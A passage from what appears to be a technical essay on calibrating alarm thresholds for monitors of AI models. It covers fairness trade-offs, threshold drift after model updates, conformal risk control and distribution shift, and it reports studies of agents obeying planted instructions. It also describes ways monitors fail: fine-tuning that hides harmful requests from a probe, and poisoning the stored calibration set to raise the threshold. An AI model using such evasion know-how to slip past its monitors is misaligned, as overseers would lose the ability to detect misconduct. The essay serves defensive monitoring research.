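They proved that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and that all three can hold approximately only if one of those conditions is nearly met.

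The reason is simple. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate. If bad items have an average score of x and harmless items an average of y, then p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If a monitor reports calibrated probabilities and model B produces harmful transcripts more often than model A, the monitor can't give both models the same average score on harmful transcripts and the same average score on harmless ones, unless it scores every harmful transcript 1 and every harmless one 0. So if an imperfect monitor scores the two models' harmful transcripts equally on average, it will score B's harmless transcripts higher on average than A's. An auditor who finds this gap has not necessarily found a fault in the monitor.

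### The case for a single risk threshold

No rule can equalize everything, so the operator has to decide what is worth equalizing. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue for equalizing the standard used to decide each case, so that people who pose the same risk get the same decision whichever group they belong to. They argue that the resulting differences in error rates mostly reflect how risk is distributed in each group.

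Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrate the argument with diabetes screening in a 2023 expanded version of the paper. One medical recommendation is to screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, which would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Screening 75% of each group would require a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a test they ought to have and some white Americans would have a test that isn't worth the trouble. The fixed-flag-rate rule has the same effect on the models in the table, where a transcript from model B raises an alarm only if it has at least a 27% chance of being bad, compared with 1.1% for model A.

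The same example shows the problem with using one raw threshold. Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. If a risk estimate leaves out race, patients at its 1.5% threshold have an actual risk of about 1% if they are white and 3% if they are Asian. A shared threshold applies the same standard to everyone only if the same estimate corresponds to the same actual risk in each group.

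Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that a single risk threshold does the most good when nothing else constrains the decision. They also proved that if groups must have equal flag rates or equal false-positive rates, the best available rule uses a different risk threshold for each group. They estimated the effects of these constraints with data on defendants from Broward County, Florida, assuming that judges would detain 30% of defendants under every rule. Compared with a single threshold, equal detention rates raised estimated violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and 17% of the detainees were people whom the single threshold would have released. With equal false-positive rates, the figures were 7% and 14%.

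The paper also describes a method that equalizes flag rates by converting each person's score to a percentile within their own group and then applying one threshold to the percentiles. An operator who converts each model's suspicion scores to percentiles to make them comparable has therefore adopted the fixed-flag-rate rule, perhaps without noticing.

The argument for a single risk threshold depends on conditions, most of which Corbett-Davies and Goel state. One is that errors do equal harm in every group. If model B can change production systems and model A only answers homework questions, a miss on model B probably does more harm, so its risk threshold should be lower. Another is that the decision maker cares only about the average outcome. A developer who would accept a worse average outcome to avoid a small chance of disaster may want a stricter standard for models whose behaviour is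 less well understood.

Cases also have to be separable, meaning that the value of flagging one does not depend on which others are flagged. This can easily fail for AI agents. If ten transcripts belong to the same attempted break-in, reviewing one may reveal the rest, and reviewing the tenth adds little. Limited capacity is less of a problem. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues show that with a fixed number of detentions, a single threshold still does the most good and only its level changes, as in the earlier example of the overloaded review team.

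The hardest condition to meet is that the risk estimates are accurate, which calibration alone does not ensure. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates each applicant's risk from their postal code and ignores income and credit history. The bank's estimates can be calibrated even though it denies loans to creditworthy people who live in poor neighbourhoods. In AI monitoring, a monitor that scored every transcript from model A at the model's base rate of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but would never raise an alarm at a threshold of 1 in 101.

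### Averages and margins

Under the fixed-risk rule, the operator holds models A and B to the same standard, but 14% of model B's alarms are true, compared with only 7.2% of model A's. Someone who saw only the precision might conclude that the operator was stricter with model A. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The threshold sets the minimum risk that triggers an alarm, but precision also depends on the cases far above that minimum, and model B has more of them.

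Discrimination researchers encountered the problem in the "outcome test", which compares how often decisions about different groups turn out to be right. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls it one of the most popular empirical approaches in the field. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an invented example of police searches. Some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, some black drivers have a 50% chance, and all other drivers have a 1% chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would suggest that they are too quick to search black drivers, although they use the same standard for everyone.

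Adding the search rate does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, police search 71% of a "red" group and 64% of a "blue" group, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red and 35% for blue, but they fit equally well with 30% for red and 25% for blue if guilt is easier to recognize in the blue group. The same flag rates and precisions can therefore occur whether the red group's threshold is lower or higher than the blue group's.

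Simoiu and colleagues had to infer the hidden thresholds statistically from 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. The operator of an AI monitor has an easier task because the scores are recorded. Reviewers can read transcripts that scored close to each model's threshold and compare how many are bad. Under the fixed-flag-rate rule, about 27 in 100 of these transcripts would be bad for model B and one in 100 for model A, which would show that the rule is more lenient with model B.

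Precision is still useful for judging a model's conduct when read together with the flag rate. Their product is the share of all traffic that is both bad and flagged, so the base rate must be at least that high. Under the fixed-flag-rate rule, the product is 0.67% for model B, so at least 0.67% of its transcripts are bad, however easy or hard its misconduct is to recognize. For model A the product is only 0.08%, which could mean either that the model behaves well or that the monitor misses most of its misconduct.

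### From groups of people to AI models

Most of the research behind these results concerns fairness between groups of people, often in decisions about detention or loans. The same mathematics applies to AI models because it doesn't depend on whether the items being classified are defendants or transcripts. Chouldechova's identity counts items in four categories, Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is about averages, and the argument for a single risk threshold requires only that errors have bad consequences.

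The moral reasons for giving groups of people equal error rates apply only partly to AI models. A defendant wrongly rated as high risk may lose his freedom, and may reasonably object that innocent people in another group are less likely to lose theirs. Nobody has a comparable complaint when an alarm only sends a transcript to a reviewer, but users could have one if the alarm blocks their work. Under the fixed-risk rule, the monitor would interrupt 5.7% of harmless tasks for model B's users and 1.0% for model A's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar distinction for people, suggesting that equal miss rates may matter most when a flag leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates when it leads to detention.

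The fixed-risk rule requires a developer to use a model's identity in estimating risk, which developers are usually free to do. By contrast, laws often restrict the use of race or sex in decisions about people, even where it would make risk estimates more accurate.

Measuring the outcome is harder. The studies of COMPAS counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them again within two years. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard errors in such labels as perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field, because arrests depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. They warn of a feedback loop in which police patrol where they have recorded crime, and so record more crime there.

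The fixed-risk rule can create the same loop. If the operator believes that model B misbehaves often, the operator lowers its threshold, so reviewers read more of its transcripts and find more misconduct. An operator who estimates the base rate from the number of finds will then lower the threshold again, even if model B's conduct has not changed. The fixed-flag-rate rule biases the number of finds downward instead, because a worse model gets a higher threshold, which hides some of the additional misconduct.

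Reviewing a random sample of all transcripts, flagged or not, avoids both biases, but when misconduct is rare, reviewers must read many transcripts to find a few bad ones. A sample of 1,000 transcripts from model B would contain about ten bad ones, while a sample of the same size from model A would contain only about one. More than a third of such samples from model A would contain none.

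## Experiments in which the monitored model was changed

The thresholds calculated so far depend on score distributions that the operator is assumed to know. That knowledge goes out of date when developers retrain the monitor to catch new attacks or replace the monitored model with a newer version, because either change can raise or lower the scores of items that are no more dangerous than before.

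### Updating the monitor

The best practical case for the fixed-false-positive rule comes from Berlin's work at Cisco. Cisco's customers set their own responses to a detector's scores, and they keep those settings when Cisco replaces the detector. Cisco wants to avoid releasing a detector that flags 1 in 200 harmless requests at a setting that used to flag 1 in 1,000.

Berlin replaces the detector's raw score with a measure of how rare such a score is among harmless items. Before each release, the developer runs the new detector on a large collection of harmless items and sorts the scores. For example, a threshold at the 100th highest of 100,000 scores gives a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The developer fits a curve through these points to convert any raw score into a false-positive rate, then uses a fixed table to convert that rate into the score that customers see. A customer score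 of 0.3 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Because the developer refits the curve for every release, a customer who blocks requests at 0.5 doesn't need to change that threshold.

The method needs only harmless items, which are plentiful and comparatively easy to measure. Attacks are rare (usually below 0.1% of traffic, according to Cisco), and attackers switch tactics when detectors improve, so a collection of known attacks covers only the tactics they have already used.

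Berlin tested the method on 284,807 European card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud detector on 30% of them, fitted the scale to 59,706 harmless transactions from the remainder and checked it on another 139,315. When the target false-positive rate was 1%, the actual rate was 1.023%, and when the target was 0.1%, it was 0.1005%. Such a scale is useful because similar cuts in the false-positive rate can require very different changes in the raw threshold. Raising the raw threshold from 0.0036 to 0.0207 cut the rate from 1% to 0.1%, but cutting it to 0.01% required a threshold of 0.9993.

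The test used one detector and no update, so it shows that the method can hit a target but does not compare successive releases. Berlin also drew the calibration and test transactions at random from the same data, which guaranteed that harmless traffic stayed much the same after calibration, as the method requires. New kinds of harmless traffic would change the false-positive rate at every threshold.

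A threshold chosen without considering the attack rate can also produce mostly false alarms. At the 0.1% setting, the detector caught 83% of the fraud, which works out to about 200 true alarms and 140 false ones in the test data. If fraud had been ten times rarer, precision at the same setting would have dropped from 59% to about 13%.

### Replacing the model under a probe

Berlin's detector can change while the requests it reads stay the same. A new version of the monitored model, however, changes a probe's input even if users send the same requests.

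Shire and Kim measured how model updates affect a monitor with a fixed threshold, using 16 updates of publicly available models with up to 9 billion parameters from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Phi and Tulu series. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old version to recognize harmful requests and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new version, using the same requests.

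The updates fell into two groups. The first had seven updates, six of which turned a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a version trained to follow instructions. Five of the seven were tested on one collection of requests and two were tested on two, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests. The second group had nine updates, selected in advance by a written rule, and most were between versions already trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in two of these updates, fell by more than half in one and stayed between those limits in six. The table shows some of the results.

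| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the rate before | Detection rate before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
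| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |

The multiples are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless requests, which is why the first multiple is higher than 15.12% divided by 1.01%.

In most of these updates, the ROC curve hardly changed, but the fixed threshold corresponded to a different point on it. Wherever the false-positive rate doubled, the detection rate also rose, as it would if the threshold had been lowered. The update from Mistral Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect and halved the detection rate. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed both changes.

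The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Updating Llama 3 Instruct to Llama 3.1 Instruct more than doubled the false-positive rate when the probe averaged the activations over the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead read the activations at the last position and reselected the probe's layer, the same update cut the rate by at least half. They caution against concluding that updates from base models do more damage than other updates, because the two groups also differed in how the models received the requests.

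Shire and Kim then fine-tuned one Mistral model on three datasets to compare the effects of different kinds of training. Two datasets were meant to make the model safer, and one taught it to follow general instructions. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the safety training moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general training did. One of the safety datasets overlapped with the test requests, but the other did not and had a similar effect. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless requests towards the side of the probe associated with harm. They ran each kind of training only once at each training length, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result means that an update intended to improve a model's behaviour can cause many false alarms.

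Nearly all of these changes can be detected by running stored harmless requests through the new model and looking at their scores. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the average and spread of those scores. Across the layers they tested in the first group, the estimate flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and 10% of the others. A check based on a drop in AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

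### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim compared two ways to repair a threshold without labelling new data. One scores 1,000 stored harmless requests with the new model and sets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1%. This is Berlin's method applied to a single threshold. In the first group's nine tests, this repair brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

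The reset does not guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral update at the top of the table, detection was 40% before the update, 79% after it, and 35% after the reset. The 79% came from a threshold that was far too low for the new model. In the tests on other models, detection after the reset was close to its old level or above it.

The alternative, quantile transfer, uses ordinary traffic without labels. If the old threshold equaled the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores before the update, the new threshold is set to the tenth-highest score after it. When 1% of requests were harmful both before and after the update, this worked nearly as well, with a false-positive rate between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

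Quantile transfer is the same as the fixed-flag-rate rule, because keeping the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores means flagging 1% of traffic, whatever it contains. Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful requests from 1% to 5% when the monitored model was updated. The additional harmful requests took up top places in the ranking, which raised the threshold above the scores of many other harmful requests. The false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%, depending on the test. When 25% of requests were harmful, the monitor detected at most 7% of the harmful ones.

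In that experiment the users changed, but a change in the model's behavior would have the same effect on a monitor that scores that behavior. Suppose an update makes model A from the earlier examples misbehave ten times as often, matching model B, without changing its style. Resetting the threshold on harmless transcripts would leave it at 2.33, and weekly alarms would rise from 1,079 to 1,790. Quantile transfer would raise the threshold to 2.66, which would keep weekly alarms at 1,079 but reduce detection from 80% to about 69%.

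If an update made model B behave as well as model A, quantile transfer would lower model B's threshold from 2.33 to 2.12, and false alarms would rise from 990 to about 1,700 a week.

Resetting the threshold on stored requests avoids these errors only if the requests are harmless. Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 stored requests with the harmful requests that the probe scored highest. Since the rule allows ten alarms per 1,000, the new threshold was above the score of every harmless request, and the monitor caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful requests. The researchers chose the worst possible contamination, as an attacker with access to the stored requests might. Accidental contamination would usually do less damage, but it would also raise the threshold.

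Harmless requests also cannot show whether detection has fallen. In another experiment, Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harmful request from the probe. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least ten percentage points without affecting either the AUROC check or the estimated false-positive rate. A small set of secret, labelled harmful requests revealed the drop in all three attempts.

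### When the ranking changes too

A new threshold can compensate for a shift in scores only if bad items still rank above harmless ones. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B after 12 kinds of update and found that this ranking often got worse. The AUROC, which measures the ranking, fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, but in 43% to 54% of cases after various forms of fine-tuning.

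Large drops in accuracy occurred in 57% of cases for probes trained to detect personal information, but in only 8% for those trained to distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Retraining a probe on the updated model restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the activations still contained the information, but in a different form.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shire and Kim, who found that AUROC fell much less for their fine-tuned models. The two studies used different models, data and tasks, and Shire and Kim say they cannot tell which of these explains the difference.

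The studies also measured success differently. Duan proposes translating the new model's activations back into the old model's terms, and by his AUROC-based measure this repaired all 111 damaged probes he tried it on. When Shire and Kim applied the same idea, the AUROC held up but the false-positive rate often missed its target. With one version of the translation, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. A developer who uses this repair therefore still has to check the threshold afterwards.

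Other work supports the need for that check. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes still ranked requests fairly well after updates that removed models' refusals, but most did little better than chance at the old threshold. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous study, submitted for review in October 2026, in which thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate no longer gave that rate, although the ranking was preserved. Resetting the thresholds restored the rate only when the harmless requests used to reset them came from the same population as the original calibration set.

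### Moving a monitor to a different model

A developer may also want to use a monitor on a model it was not calibrated for. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a monitor that scores saved versions of a model during training rather than single transcripts. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. The monitor measures how far the model's activations have moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and uses a regression to predict the share of misaligned answers. It raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%.

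The monitor worked well on the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for which Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated it. It missed 1.8% of 217 dangerous versions and flagged 2.0% of safe ones when it used a random forest, a regression that averages many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues then applied monitors built from these four models, without adjustment, to two models with 14 billion parameters.

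| Monitor for Qwen 14B | Share of dangerous versions missed | Share of safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, unadjusted | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest, threshold lowered to 3.5% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Random forest, refitted to Qwen 14B | 16.4% | 0% |
| Ridge regression, unadjusted | 34.5% | 0% |
| Ridge regression, threshold lowered to 5% | 18.2% | 3.2% |

The unadjusted random forest raised no alarm on any of the 117 versions of Qwen 14B, though 55 were dangerous. An operator with a target for false positives would have seen nothing wrong, because there were no false positives. Lowering the threshold recovered much of the detection, but the AUROC was only 0.83, compared with 0.93 after refitting, so part of the problem was how the forest ranked the versions. The ridge regression, a simpler linear method, kept an AUROC of 0.94 on the new model, and lowering its threshold halved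 its misses. Nghiem and colleagues chose the lowered thresholds by looking at the test results, so an operator would probably do somewhat worse.

On the other model, Phi-4, the same monitors missed nothing, and the random forest flagged 7.4% of safe versions. The four calibration models included a smaller Qwen but no Phi, so calibrating on a model from the same family did not make the transfer safer. Two test models are too few to explain why the monitors transferred more safely to Phi-4.

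*Detecting Safety Training Modification* gives a further example of a shared threshold that travels poorly.

A 2026 study used a single threshold for 14 models to detect from their activations whether someone had altered their safety training. When the threshold was recalibrated with each model left out in turn, it ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 standard deviations and classified 71% of the omitted models correctly.

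A monitor can fail in the same way when the training method changes but the model does not. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on training runs that updated only a small set of added weights. When they applied it to runs that updated all the weights of the same models, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93 and it raised alarms on few safe versions, but it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones.

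Calibration also needed examples of misconduct. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues removed most of the harmful training runs from the calibration data, which left two models with no dangerous versions, a third with three and a fourth with 65. When tested, the monitor missed every dangerous version of the first three models and 1.9% of the dangerous versions of the fourth. No safe version of any of the four models raised an alarm. Harmless data are enough to control false alarms, as Berlin argues, but no one could have detected this failure from harmless data alone.

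### Updates that change both conduct and style

None of these experiments measures how alarms on individual transcripts change when an update alters both a model's style and its propensity to misbehave. Berlin's test had no monitored model. Shire and Kim kept the requests and their labels fixed, and a harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it. Their results therefore show changes in how a model represents requests, but not whether the new version behaved better or worse.

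Nghiem and colleagues trained each of four models on two sets of answers to the same prompts, one dangerous and one benign. Benign training also moved the activations a long way, in one model 72% as far as dangerous training did, but only dangerous training raised the share of misaligned answers above 6%. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous versions and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, but it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not produce a reliable threshold. Because the monitor scores whole versions of a model, these results do not show what would happen to a threshold for single transcripts.

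Even resetting the threshold on stored harmless requests is uncertain when the monitor scores a model's actions. The operator has to run the requests through the new model, which can misbehave on them even though they are harmless. If nobody reviews the results, the calibration set will include any such misconduct, and the reset will fix the overall flag rate rather than the false positive rate.

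Suppose an update gives model A the higher scores of model C and the conduct of model B. At the old threshold of 2.33, weekly alarms would rise from 1,079 to about 4,270, mostly because of the change in style. If reviewers removed the bad transcripts from the calibration set, resetting the threshold to a 1% false-positive rate would move it to 2.83. There would then be 1,790 alarms a week, and the increase over 1,079 would reflect the worse conduct. Without the review, the same reset would move the threshold to 3.22. The monitor would raise 1,000 alarms a week, slightly fewer than before the update, but it would miss about 325 bad transcripts instead of 20.

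## Experiments in which traffic differed from the calibration set

A threshold can miss its target false-positive rate even when neither the monitor nor the monitored model has changed. The operator sets the threshold on a sample of past harmless work and then applies it to new work from users. The rate may differ because the operator counted false alarms in the wrong unit, the sample was too small, or the new work is of a different kind. Collecting more of the same data helps only if the sample was too small.

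### False alarms add up over a task

An agent gives its monitor many occasions for a false alarm within one task. If each of n steps has a false-positive rate of p and the steps are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5%, Gao calculates that 23% of five-step tasks will raise an alarm, rising to 40% for ten steps and 64% for 20. These figures assume that steps are independent, which real steps seldom are. Over ten steps, the rate per task could range from 5%, if the same tasks set off the monitor at every step, to 50%, if no task sets it off twice. An operator who knows only the rate per step therefore has to measure the rate per task directly.

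The choice between setting thresholds per step and per task matters most when models take different numbers of steps. Suppose a new model checks its own work and takes 20 steps on tasks that the old one finished in 10. If each step independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm for both models, false alarms would affect 64% of the new model's harmless tasks and 40% of the old one's. The operator can avoid this difference by scoring each task by its highest-scoring step and setting each model's threshold on those task scores. However, more steps mean more chances of a high score, so the new model's threshold would be higher, and a single bad step would need a higher score to raise an alarm.

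### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Gao's minimum of 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit comes from a short calculation. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, and more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above it. Then every case in the sample must have come from the lower-scoring 95%, and the probability of that is at most 0.95^m. At 59 cases it drops below 5%. In general, an operator who wants to keep the rate below α and accepts a probability δ of failure needs

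m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With the same 5% chance of failure, the minimum is 29 cases for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

A sample of this size protects only against a rate that is too high. A threshold at the highest of 59 scores has an average false-positive rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, so the monitor will usually be stricter than the operator intended and will miss more misconduct. Berlin's planning rule is meant for operators who want to come close to the target from either side. For a target p and a relative error r, they need about

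n = 4 / (r²·p)

harmless items. If an error of half the target is acceptable, this comes to 16/p, or 320 items for a 5% target, 1,600 for 1% and 16,000 for 0.1%.

Even 1,600 items are too few for comparing models. If the operator used samples of that size to set 1% thresholds for models A and B from the earlier examples, each model would raise between 500 and 1,500 false alarms a week. Chance alone could put the two totals about 700 apart, which is nearly as many as the 711 alarms added by the tenfold difference in their misconduct. With 40,000 harmless transcripts from each model, the difference due to chance would shrink to about 140.

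Small samples cause this much scatter in practice too. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) describes a detector of hidden marks in the output of AI agents, with a threshold set to a 5% target. Over 20 random splits into 200 calibration items and 800 test items, the measured rates ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if all the items were unmarked, which is enough to explain the deviations from the target.

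These sample sizes refer to independent cases. Ten attempts at one task, or eight replies that follow one template, may get such similar scores that they provide little more information than a single case.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold with a proven limit on the false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to their monitors of unfinished outputs. They count a harmless sequence as a false alarm if any of its scores crosses the threshold, so the limit applies to whole sequences and already accounts for false alarms accumulating over steps.

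The operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of harmless sequences in the calibration set, k is the number of these that raise an alarm, and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The proof is about ranks. If a new harmless sequence comes from the same source as the n old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all of them are ranked by their most suspicious score. It can raise an alarm only from one of the top k + 1 places. With 200 harmless sequences and a 5% limit, the operator can allow nine alarms in the calibration set, because 10/201 is just under 5%.

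The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For any one set of 200, the true rate still has a 45% chance of being above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. Gao's method offers the same kind of guarantee. With 200 cases and 95% confidence, it would allow four alarms in the calibration set instead of nine, and the higher threshold would miss more misconduct.

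Both versions kept false alarms within their limits in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments. Some of the experiments used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, in which a wrong solution counted as bad. Of the two monitored models, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and a small Mistral model solved 26%. When the monitors caught a wrong solution, they flagged it about halfway through, earlier than a more elaborate method that fits a separate statistical model for each step.

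Detection depended on the quality of the scores. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies in one collection when the scores came from a classifier trained for that collection. They caught fewer than 80% in conversations where testers had tried to provoke harmful replies and the scores came from the general-purpose Llama Guard. On the Mistral model's mathematics, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% when the model's own confidence in its words replaced the external scorer. The false-alarm limit in that test was 30%, far looser than the 0.1% or 1% that an operator with heavy traffic would want.

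The same method can limit missed detections instead, if the calibration set contains enough bad sequences. By the formula above, a 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 bad sequences. At model A's base rate, reviewers would have to read about 19,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many.

Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that calibration cases and future cases are so alike that their order carries no information. Schirmer and colleagues ensured this by calibrating and testing their monitors on data from the same source, but an operator who releases a monitor to the public cannot be sure the assumption holds.

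### New tasks and new users

In an audit covering four prediction tasks, Gao fixed thresholds on one set of cases and then tested on another. Each cell in the table shows the false-positive rate, followed by the detection rate, for monitors that combined a probe with features of the visible text.

| Event to predict | Calibration cases without the event | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request has high stakes | 69 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
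| The model will refuse | 372 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| An agent will obey planted instructions | 100 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two tasks, false alarms stayed within the limits, with some loss of detection. In the test with planted instructions, however, the 10% thresholds of the three main monitors flagged 14 or 15 of 75 harmless cases (18.7% to 20.0%). Accumulation over attempts can't explain this, because Gao set the thresholds on whole cases of up to ten attempts each. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a monitor would have flagged 14 or more cases with a probability of only about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The test cases involved new user tasks, which evidently produced higher scores.

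In the same test, the probe with the AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. The AUROC describes how well the probe ranked single attempts, whereas the threshold had to stay above the highest-scoring harmless attempt in nearly every case. Detection also depended heavily on how Gao defined a case. When each case consisted of one attempt instead of ten, the text-only monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt was used.

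False alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor raised both of its false alarms on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where it flagged 14% of the harmless cases, compared with 2.7% overall.

When some kinds of work raise more false alarms than others, the overall false-positive rate changes with the mix of work. Suppose 90% of model A's harmless transcripts are ordinary coding, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 10% are security testing, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%. If security testing grows to 30% of the work, the overall rate rises to 2% and the monitor raises about 1,000 more false alarms a week, even though the rate for each kind of work stays the same.

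*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of such shifts. It tested five detectors of harmful requests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection. One detector, MTK, compares a request's activations with those of known harmless and harmful requests. The table shows its results and those of a linear probe.

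| Model | Harmless prompts flagged by MTK | Harmless prompts flagged by the probe | Probe's detection before and after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 95.4%, 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 88.0%, 68.3% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 16.6% | 76.5%, 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 16.4% | 76.5%, 40.3% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly have raised a false-positive rate to about 9%, but not to 27%. On WildChat, the other collection of real chats, the rate also exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. A larger sample of curated prompts would not have helped. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat subsets no larger than the Dolly set, the false-positive rate was lower than with the threshold calibrated on Dolly.

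Part of the problem was that MTK and the probe already used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless requests, which gave the Dolly calibration prompts unusually low scores. An operator can easily make this mistake by taking training and calibration data from the same source. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because a detector that measures only the improbability of a text, without using such examples, also exceeded the target on all four models.

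For anyone comparing models, the difference between them is as troubling as the excess. An operator who followed the fixed-false-positive rule exactly would still have seen MTK flag more than twice as many harmless prompts from the same users on Mistral as on Llama 3.

Resetting the thresholds on real-user prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered detection (see the table for the probe), because much of the earlier detection came from thresholds that were too low. Small threshold errors can still matter after a reset. On Llama 2, MTK's detection of one of the 12 families of harmful prompts rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

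In Xiao's email experiment, calibration also made the better-behaved model, GPT-6.1 Sol, look worse than GPT-6 Luna. Besides the fixed threshold of 0.5, Xiao tried a calibrated one that raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from either model. On 192 new harmless replies from each model, the calibrated threshold flagged 7.8% of Luna's and 35.9% of Sol's. It also caught only one of the 19 Luna replies that passed a planted instruction on to later agents, while the fixed threshold caught 11.

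Both the request templates and the format of the stored emails changed between calibration and testing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In an earlier test that reused the same templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms. The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 templates. If replies to the same template get similar scores, the set is closer to 24 independent cases than to 192, and Gao's method would not have set a threshold even for a 10% limit.

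A threshold set on one collection of ordinary chats may not work on another. Karne's thresholds for flagging 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, while thresholds for flagging 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. The text classifier Qwen3Guard also missed more harmful requests with the LMSYS threshold. Of 344 harmful requests that the monitored model sometimes answered, it missed 330 with that threshold and 245 with the WildChat one.

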